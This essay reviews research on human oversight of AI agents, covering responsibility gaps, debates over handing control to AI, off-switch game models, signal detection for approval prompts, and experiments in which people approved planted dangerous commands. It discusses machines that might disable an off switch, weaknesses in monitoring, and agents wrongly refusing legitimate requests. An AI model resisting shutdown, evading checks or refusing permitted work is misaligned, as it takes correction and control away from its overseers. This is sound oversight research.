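The account requires the system to represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions instead of a flat list of rules, keep records that a person can read, and take up revisions quickly. According to Baum and colleagues, the record of deployed agents suggests that they don't yet meet these requirements. They conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk agents depends on meeting them, organisations should postpone using those agents until they do.

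Baum and colleagues also limit the account to one person who supervises one or more agents, so it doesn't cover the housing office, which has two officers and a city as principal. This affects their answer to the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who objects that many good reasons hold for everyone. If anyone would have reason to protect a confidential draft, an agent's protecting it doesn't show who controls the agent. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter the agenda through a role: confidentiality binds the research leader as a member of her institution, and mentoring binds her as the supervisor of these students. But Ruth and Karim have the same role, so in their office this reply would identify the job without settling which officer is responsible.

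### Why nobody can finish writing the agenda

Baum and colleagues give two reasons why extending the agenda to fill gaps could never make it complete.

One is that the force of a reason depends on context. The agent may be allowed to decline unsolicited media requests, for example, but that permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can invalidate a conclusion that was sound before. The research leader could add an exception for collaborators, but that will have exceptions too, such as when the collaborator is writing about a colleague's disciplinary hearing. The paper draws on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that the same fact may count for an action in one situation and against it in another, depending on what else is true.

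Not all moral philosophers accept this, but the argument depends only on a modest version of it. Baum and colleagues treat it as a working assumption and concede that it would fail in any field where repeated revisions converged on one stable text. They also think an agenda needs some general anchors, such as the usual duties of a role, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to follow.

The other reason is that reasonable people disagree, as John Rawls argued. Two careful research leaders with the same job could write different agendas in good faith, and each may be unsure of her own weighting. The agenda therefore has to stay open to revision and to challenge by the people it affects, and it should show which of its judgments are provisional.

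The two reasons have different implications for machines. If the problem is context, someone has to judge each case, but a machine with good enough judgment could do that. This argument counts against rules more than against AI. But greater skill does not settle a disagreement over which of two reasonable weightings should bind the people affected, so someone with the standing to decide has to choose, as with the last grant in the housing office.

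### Whether escalation triggers inherit the problem

If the agenda can't cover everything, much depends on whether the agent stops to ask at the right moments. In the week when the students lost out, most of the triggers would not have fired. The agent had a good reason for each refusal, so it may not have been uncertain, and declining a meeting is routine and no single meeting mattered much. Only a trigger for drift could have caught the pattern, and someone would have had to decide beforehand to count refusals by type of sender. A research leader would think to count refused students only if she already suspected that students were at risk, and she had failed to write that concern down.

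A more general trigger works better. Suppose the agent receives 20 requests from students and 80 from other people, and declines 16 of the students' requests (80%) and 24 of the others (30%). If it were instructed to report any group whose refusal rate is more than double everyone else's, it would flag the students, even though nobody had mentioned mentoring. It could also flag salespeople, whom she is happy to refuse every time. Someone still has to choose the groups, and finer groups produce more alarms, which could leave her answering prompts all day again.

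Ethical triggers, which tell an agent to ask whenever a case raises an ethical question, also fail if the agent doesn't notice the question. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on ready-made ethical vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better.

The paper does not directly answer the worry that the triggers inherit the problem. Its closest reply is that the agenda was never supposed to be complete, since a demand for completeness "would inherit precisely the problem it was meant to solve". Inspection should bring up for the next round what the principal misses in this one. That is a fair answer for the students, who can have their meetings a week late, but it does little for a family that spent the week in a car because no trigger fired.

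The agenda seems to reduce the problem when people can repair the mistakes. When they can't, the research leader may have to go back to approving the action itself. She can manage this for manuscripts because an agent sends out far fewer of them than replies about meetings.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer can't fully foresee what such a machine will do as it keeps learning, and the operator doesn't control each action, so blaming either may be unfair.

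In practice, somebody often takes the blame anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The safety driver in the Uber crash, covered in a later section, is an obvious candidate. Ruth is another, if Green is right about what oversight rules do.

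Trying to close the responsibility gap can easily create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for something they had little control over. An office does this if it appoints a signatory so that someone is always responsible, but doesn't give the signatory control.

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap without this result by separating answering from blame. The research leader owes the student an explanation. She may offer a justification (the refusals were right) or an excuse (the agenda should have put supervision first, but she could not reasonably have known that). She is open to blame only if both fail. The student has the standing to demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. They call this duty to answer strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict offences in law, because she has it even if she did nothing wrong.

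The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity, and if the agenda was flawless, it contains nothing to revise. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The research leader had no chance to respond at the moment of the harm, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm each time she wrote or revised the agenda.

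On this view, there is usually more than enough responsibility. The provider and the research leader can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one's responsibility does not reduce the other's. This leaves open who pays compensation.

It could also look like a new crumple zone, because the principal has to answer without being at fault. The reasoning points to whoever wrote the instruction and chose the system, though, rather than to Ruth, who had little chance to take precautions. But Baum and colleagues admit that a principal may have to copy an employer's rules into the agenda, and she then answers for constraints that other people wrote. It may also be hard to separate owing an answer from deserving blame once a newspaper has found the family who were in the car.

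### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda, but a student in crisis asks for a meeting that week in only one of their groups. Only that leader has a harm to answer for, though the other was no more careful. Philosophers call this moral luck. Baum and colleagues concede that their account shifts this luck without removing it, since much now depends on whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that came up. They reply that bad luck does not become fault, because a leader who could not have foreseen the case has an excuse, and that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This reply is convincing about blame, but the unlucky leader still has to explain herself to a student and the other leader does not.

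The illusion of control is probably the more serious objection in practice. An agenda, an inspection log and a trail of revisions look like control whether or not anybody uses them. Baum and colleagues answer that their requirements make this illusion easier to recognise, though they do not claim to prevent it. A flat checklist is visibly different from a structured set of reasons, and filing logs is different from reading them for patterns. The principal also remains answerable however tidy the paperwork is. But someone still has to recognise the illusion, and the person with the best view of the paperwork is usually the one who produced it. An auditor could learn more by planting a bad pattern in the log and checking whether anyone found it than from the paperwork.

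### Whether people should keep the final say

All these accounts assume that a person should be in charge. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, points out that people want human control for different purposes, and that the human's proper place depends on the purpose. For safety, the human should be wherever evidence shows that human control reduces errors. For responsibility, an organisation has more freedom in where it places the human, as long as it assigns responsibility clearly. For dignity, on most accounts, a person has to make the final decision before a lethal act. For democratic engagement, the people affected need to be able to understand and challenge decisions. For the stability of institutions, even the appearance of control may be enough, though Davidovic does not endorse this as a good reason.

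The best argument for handing decisions to machines is safety. Once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, the argument goes, people should drive far less, if at all. The same would hold for a machine that prevented disasters or treated disease better than any person could, because each human override that made things worse would harm someone. Davidovic accepts that where safety is the aim, only evidence should decide where to place the human in the process. Safety alone therefore gives no reason to keep a supervisor who adds errors.

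Some people would go much further. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this prospect unattractive but considers every alternative worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. That argument is about what would happen if companies built such AI, so it could be right even if handing over control would be wrong.

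The intrinsic argument on the other side is that a machine should not make certain decisions, however well it makes them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See, among others, has raised this objection to autonomous weapons. Davidovic notes that it could extend to end-of-life care or the distribution of social services. A homeless applicant might reply that she cares more about getting a room than about who chose her. No experiment could settle that disagreement. But anyone who holds the intrinsic view shouldn't be satisfied with Ruth's signature, because the view requires a human to make the decision in a meaningful sense.

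The democratic argument for human control does not depend on people making better decisions than AI. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. According to *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy in the far future, democratic institutions could still correct errors and accommodate reasonable disagreement in a world transformed by AI. A supporter of a handover can answer that voters already delegate decisions to courts and central banks, and might choose to delegate more. Much depends on whether voters could take the power back. A city that lets agents rank its applications can stop next month if its officers still know how to do the work, but a society that had entrusted its whole direction to a superintelligence might be unable to reverse that decision.

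Davidovic observes that nobody can yet hold a machine responsible in any meaningful way, so some person must be responsible. If strict answerability is sound, a person can answer for an agent's decisions because they set the terms on which it acted. Accountability is then a good reason for people to keep control of those terms, but a much weaker reason to have a person approve every case.

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about this in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had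 said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the displacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason for some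 caution about their motives but does not make them wrong.

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political positioning while they built much the same products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that the original inference was reasonable, partly because other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

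Amodei also said that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but some cases are both. An agent can rank forty applications for twelve grants from beginning to end, and the ranking determines who gets shelter. The agents are arguably just completing a task if the city has defined "most vulnerable" and can change that definition. If nobody has defined it, they are governing a small part of the city without anyone having decided that they should.

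## Formal models of delegation, asking and checking

Ruth signs every list but decides very little. Economists modelled her situation in the 1990s, with human subordinates in place of AI agents, and other researchers have since modelled how machines defer to people and how people check them. These models can show which quantities matter, such as how often the supervisor is informed, or how many good actions a reviewer refuses for each bad one she stops. They can't show what those quantities are in a real office, so the payoffs and most of the probabilities below are invented.

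### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who hires a subordinate to find and propose a project. The possible projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad. The boss and the subordinate each put some effort into learning what every project would yield, and each learns either everything or nothing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

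The boss has formal authority, so she can always overrule the subordinate. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because it benefits her on average and a blind choice could give her the very bad project. If neither is informed, they do nothing. His proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he is informed and she is not.

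Suppose Ruth understands the files well enough to choose for herself on one morning in ten (E = 0.1), and the AI agents do on nine mornings in ten (e = 0.9). The agents' list then stands on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%, of mornings. Ruth decides on 10%, and on the other 9% nobody knows enough to pay anyone. She keeps the right to decide throughout, but has real authority on one morning in ten. (The multiplication assumes that her good mornings and the agents' are independent. Without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.)

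Aghion and Tirole call this acceptance rubber-stamping, though it is the best the boss can do with what she knows. How much she knows is partly her choice, which depends on what she gains by being informed. Let B be the value to her of her preferred project, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. She then gains (1 − αe)B by being informed. If B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5, she gains 55. If α rises to 0.9 because his aims have come closer to hers, she gains only 19. She therefore checks a subordinate less when his aims are closer to hers.

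The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seem to have made a similar trade-off, since they chose efficient rather than perfect oversight of their coding agents. The interviews can't show whether they found the right balance.

Workload and urgency also reduce checking. A boss with more subordinates has less attention for each (a later section covers how many agents one person can supervise). Urgency reduces checking because study delays the decision. Suppose the ranking agent proposes a new scoring rule to run until the end of the month, and the office can pay nobody until it adopts a rule. Ruth and Karim expect the agent's rule to do half a unit of good per day, and a rule they had studied and chosen themselves to do a full unit. Each day of study gives them a one-in-five chance of finding the better rule. With ten days left, another day of study loses half a unit to delay but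 adds an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.9 units over the remaining nine days, so they should study. With three days left, it adds only 0.2 units, less than the half unit lost, so they should sign off on the agent's rule at once.

A second supervisor may help less than expected. When several bosses share the benefit of a good decision, each does all the work of her own checking but gets only part of the benefit, so Ruth may leave the list to Karim while he leaves it to her. Aghion and Tirole find that this effect usually outweighs the benefit of a second checker when checking gets only slightly harder as a person does more of it. If it gets harder very quickly, so that one person can do only a little checking well, two people may catch more.

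An uninformed boss can still make some use of her right to refuse. If her subordinate's evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it as soon as he shows it to her, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't one of the harmful ones. Ruth, for example, could refuse any list without proof that it ranks every household sleeping outdoors above every household with a roof. She wouldn't have to read twenty-eight more files, but she would have to know beforehand which failure to rule out.

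### Where the employee differs from an AI agent

The subordinate in this model has his own interests, because some projects bring him perks, experience or less work. Several of the results depend on these interests.

The effect of overruling on initiative is the part of the delegation literature that transfers worst to AI agents. The more often a boss overrules her subordinate, the less he gains from finding things out, and the less he tries. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to meddle. But an AI agent has no career to advance, and there is no obvious reason for it to read fewer files today because Ruth overruled it yesterday. If it doesn't, overloading Ruth reduces the city's control without making the agent try harder, and the result gives a manager no reason to assign more agents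 to one officer.

In the model, an uninformed subordinate also admits that he knows nothing, because a bad project would hurt him too. An AI agent may have no such reason and could produce a ranking anyway. The agents' list would then also go through on the 9% of mornings when nobody knew enough, raising the share of mornings decided by their list to 90%. Ruth's policy of accepting lists she can't check would become less sensible, since one in ten of the lists she accepts would be guesswork.

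*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict of interest with its principal, and that the mismatch arises because nobody can specify in advance a goal that produces the right behaviour in every situation. On this view, the fraction α still matters, but the office improves it with a better instruction instead of a bonus. This may be slightly too simple, because training can leave a system with tendencies that nobody intended, and to Ruth these could look much like private interests.

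Aghion and Tirole also suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because subordinates don't propose projects they know won't go through. An AI agent that had learned from past refusals might do the same, so a low override rate could reflect self-censorship as well as good proposals or careless review.

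### The value of asking

An agent that is unsure what its principal meant can guess or ask. The value of asking is the expected result with the answer minus the best expected result without it. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the burden of interrupting someone.

Suppose an instruction has two readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability of 0.7. Acting on the right reading has a value of 10, and acting on the wrong one has a value of −5. If the agent guesses, it should follow the likelier reading, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the value is 10, so asking adds 4.5. If the likelier reading has a probability of 0.95, guessing has an expected value of 9.25 and asking adds only 0.75.

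| Probability of the likelier reading | Result if the reading is wrong | Expected result of guessing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | −5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | −100 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If an interruption counts as a loss of 1, the agent should ask in the first and third cases and guess in the second. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" is inadequate because the agent is equally confident in the second and third cases, but a mistake would be much worse in the third.

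The second case also changes if the answer will be used again. Ruth and Karim's instruction applies to every list, so an agent that misread it would repeat the mistake every morning. If the answer is worth 0.75 each morning, a single question is worth 150 over two hundred mornings, and it still takes only one interruption. An agent that weighs each morning separately would never ask, and would run a 5% risk of getting the whole year wrong.

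All of this assumes a correct answer. Suppose instead that Karim is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because he is guessing what the city council wanted. In the first case, following his answer yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so asking is worth 1.5 instead of 4.5. In the second case, asking is worth nothing. Even if Karim named the unlikely reading, the odds would still be better than four to one that he was mistaken, so the agent would do the same thing whatever he said, and asking would waste his time.

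The agent also has to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, it will value asking at 0.75 and not ask, even though asking is worth 4.5. The formula cannot correct this error because the probability is one of its inputs.

The calculation works least well for conflicts of values. Scoring a guess as "worth 10 if right" assumes that one reading was right before anyone asked. If Karim had never chosen between illness and homelessness, he makes that choice only when he replies, so there is no earlier intention against which to score the agent's guess. One can still ask how bad it would be for the wrong person to make that choice.

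### The off-switch game

An approval prompt is also a question, answered yes or no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which "no" means switching the machine off, and ask when a machine would have reason to let a person do this. A machine with a fixed goal has reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The machine in their model aims at whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

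The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It has three options:

- Act without asking. The result is U.
- Propose the action and wait. The result is U if the person allows it, and 0 if the person switches the machine off.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.

Without the person, the machine can get the average of U or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. By waiting, the machine gets the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That average can't be lower than zero or the plain average of U, because the person removes losses and leaves gains alone. So the machine never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information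 never has negative expected value.

Suppose an agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 8 on average, 6 more than acting, because the judge blocks every bad case.

The gain depends heavily on the judge. Suppose the judge approves every good action but blocks only 13.6% of bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment, described in the next section, in which testers caught that share of dangerous commands. Deferring now yields 8 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30, or about 2.8, which is about 0.8 more than simply acting. This benefit disappears if the interruption itself lowers the payoff by more than that amount, or if the judge also refuses slightly more than 10% of the good actions. Deferring to a judge who tosses a coin is worse than simply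 acting, since half of all actions go ahead and the average falls from 2 to 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error, but the person in their model errs mostly when little is at stake, because the probability of approval rises smoothly as the action gets better. With a moderate amount of noise in their formula (β = 10), the person would approve the good action above 73% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and deferring would still gain about 3.6. The testers in Anthropic's experiment instead approved most of the commands that it mattered most to stop. A model that assumes mistakes are rare when the stakes are high will probably overestimate how well approval prompts work.

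The paper also derives the gain from deferring when the machine's belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is σ² multiplied by how sharply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, minus the size of μ multiplied by the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is therefore worth more when the machine is less certain or the person is more discerning, and worth less when the person overrules at random.

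In the game, a machine chooses whether to defer, but in the housing office the payment software waits for Ruth's signature regardless of what the agents would choose. The arithmetic is still useful there for estimating what the checkpoint is worth to the city.

### Objections to the off-switch game

The best-known difficulty is that the result depends on the machine being uncertain about U. If the machine is certain of U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. That reasoning is sound for toddlers, but a machine that wrongly regarded Ruth as a toddler would also refuse to defer to her. The incentive to defer falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty does, so a machine that keeps learning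 what people want may have less and less reason to wait for them.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, describes the needed uncertainty as a fine balance. With too little, a machine that knows its supervisor to be irrational has less reason to allow a shutdown, and with too much, it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off. In their calculations, the machine did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that benefit more when the machine had more actions to choose from, as an agent with hundreds of possible next steps would.

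The original game also lets the machine learn about U only by watching whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with other sources of information, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds such a source by having the person first communicate a preference, which the machine uses to estimate what they want. In that version, the machine leaves the switch alone if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine leaves it alone only when uncertain, and even then not always. The paper advises builders to avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

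The game also has only one person, who plays once and has a settled (if unwritten) view of what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a second human and repeated play for later work. Ruth and Karim might press the switch in different cases. If two applicants are on a par in Chang's sense, neither payment has a higher value that pressing the switch could reveal, so the agent learns only what Ruth chose.

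### Signal detection

The judge who blocks 13.6% of bad actions might be unable to recognise them, or might recognise many and hesitate to refuse. These problems would need different remedies. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes telling them apart with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people detect things under uncertainty.

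The theory gives four possible outcomes for an approval prompt. Refusing a dangerous action is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Refusing a harmless action is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct rejection, a confusing term that means the reviewer correctly rejected the idea that something was wrong.

Imagine that each prompt raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous prompts raise more on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer can't tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, marks how much suspicion she needs before she refuses. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

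- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Refusal counts as the positive response, so a high c means the reviewer refuses only on strong evidence, and a negative c means she refuses readily.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 prompts, of which 2 are dangerous. She catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and refuses 3% of all prompts. The catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment and the refusal rate from a different setting (the next section covers both), so there may be no actual reviewer with both rates.

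She refuses 30 prompts, of which on average only 0.27 are dangerous, so about one refusal in 110 stops something harmful. Her approvals are hardly more informative, since about one in 560 of the prompts she approves is dangerous, compared with one in 500 of all prompts. Nearly all her refusals block harmless work, though an auditor who saw thirty of them in the log might take them for a sign of vigilance.

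Her sensitivity is about 0.8 and her criterion is about 1.5. Assuming standard bell curves, we can calculate what would happen if she became stricter or better at telling the groups apart.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts caught, of 2 | Harmless prompts refused, of 998 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.27 | 30 |
| Same sensitivity, strict enough to catch half | 1.0 | 216 |
| Same sensitivity, strict enough to catch 90% | 1.8 | 689 |
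| Sensitivity of 3, same false-alarm rate as above | 1.7 | 30 |

Telling her to be more careful would probably move her from the first row towards the third, where she catches most of the dangerous work but also refuses more than two thirds of the harmless work. The agents would then be of little use, and someone would soon ask her to be less strict. Only the last row meets the office's needs, and to reach it she needs better evidence or more skill in judging it.

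Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break that requirement into three parts: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. Ruth has no relevant cues available for the family at place nineteen, so training her to notice and interpret cues would not improve her sensitivity to this failure.

How strict the reviewer should be depends on the stakes and on how rare dangerous prompts are. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the standard approach of choosing the criterion with the highest expected payoff. With 499 harmless prompts for every dangerous one, a neutral criterion (c = 0) is best only if a miss is 499 times as bad as a needless refusal. The reviewer in the first row behaves as though a miss were about 155 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable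 if the worst command would garble a draft letter, but it may be far too low if the worst command would delete every applicant's records.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as using a criterion for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using one that is too strict. In a pharmacy, the stakes favour suspicion. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* recommends an AI pill checker that flags readily, because a false alarm causes a minor disruption while a miss may let the wrong drug go out. This comparison leaves out the risk that a pharmacist who handles mostly false alarms might start to ignore all alarms.

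### What moves the criterion

An AI's recommendation can shift a person's criterion without measurably changing their performance. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, either alone or with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that the theme was present. Their overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of people working alone, so a test of accuracy would have missed the change.

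Another group could explore the evidence and alternative interpretations but got no recommendation. Their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Prior knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which is a broad conclusion to draw from an experiment with lay participants and word puzzles. The results still give the office a reason to test whether Ruth judges files differently when she sees the agents' ranking first.

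AI reviewers also have criteria for accepting or rejecting work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the error was always visible. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the checking behind it. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the detail increased. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%, which its catch rate alone would not have shown.

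The effect appeared mainly in the three open-weight models, while the two frontier models, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the false alarms considerably. The result is relevant to an office that hopes to have one agent check another and pass only the rejected cases to a person, because an overly suspicious checker would have Ruth spend her morning reviewing sound lists. It doesn't cover hidden errors, which are the ones that trouble her.

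### Detecting unfairness

Signal detection theory requires a fact about whether an error is present, such as whether a date in a file is wrong. Langer and colleagues argue that the theory also works for unfair outputs if someone first chooses a standard of fairness.

Suppose twenty of the forty applicants are single people and twenty are families, and the agents select five of the singles (25%) and seven of the families (35%). If the standard requires equal selection rates, Ruth's objection to the gap counts as a hit. If the standard instead puts children's needs first, the city may have intended the gap, which would make the same objection a false alarm. Her sensitivity would change even though she had seen, thought and done the same thing.

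Someone therefore has to choose the standard, and that may not be the person who checks the lists. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a case in which the provider of a hiring system sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the provider's idea of fairness would bind the employer's overseer. If it did, she would be checking the system against the provider's values, and a high score would be little evidence that the employer or the applicants shared them.

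Once the city has chosen a standard, it can test its officers by planting errors, as Green's approach would require. The test must also include sound lists that look odd, because an officer who refused everything would find every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes this point about tests that score only hits. It also describes a usual correction for small numbers, which adds a half to the hits and one to the number of errors. With two planted errors, an officer who finds both gets an adjusted hit rate of 83%, and one who finds neither gets 17%. The city would therefore have to plant many more than two to tell a skilled officer from a lucky one. It can't rely on natural errors instead, because at a rate of two per thousand prompts, collecting a hundred would take 50,000 prompts.

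## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tested how well people supervise AI agents by planting errors and counting how many the supervisors caught. The main weakness of these experiments is their lack of realism, because participants rarely have anything to lose and most of the errors are ones the researchers thought to plant.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

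The largest experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

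The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's "auto mode", an automated check that reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). According to Anthropic, the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
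|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, about 5%, so using both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, so the test's design deserves close scrutiny. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and someone who approves a deletion in a practice environment might refuse it at work, so the rate in real use could be higher than 13.6%. It could also be lower, because people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual, and real dangers are often less clear than the planted ones.

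The trial also measured only correct detections, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include a refusal by the check, but this doesn't show how many of the refused actions were harmful.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his weblog the day after the announcement that asking people to approve an action every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He noted that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He preferred to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected the agents. This would limit the damage whether or not a person or a machine noticed the bad command.

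Anthropic also reported how people use Claude Code outside the trial. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This contrast is some evidence that people engage more with plans than with permission prompts. However, users may reject a plan for different reasons, such as spotting an error, disliking the approach or changing their mind after seeing the request written out.

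Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic therefore compares the check with what people do when prompts appear, but in a good share of real sessions the alternative to the check was no review.

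### How much of the problem is fatigue

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for these results. Mitchell and colleagues report it among users of AI agents, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes it as a hypothesis for further research.

Anthropic's trial fits that hypothesis. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check blocked about the same share throughout. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

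Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it accounts for the smaller part of the failure. People in this trial who were early in a session and had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts might restore tired reviewers to that level, which is still poor. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers without testing any, finds that sending more actions to a person who tires can make the result less safe. Separate evidence is needed to show that sending fewer would make people alert.

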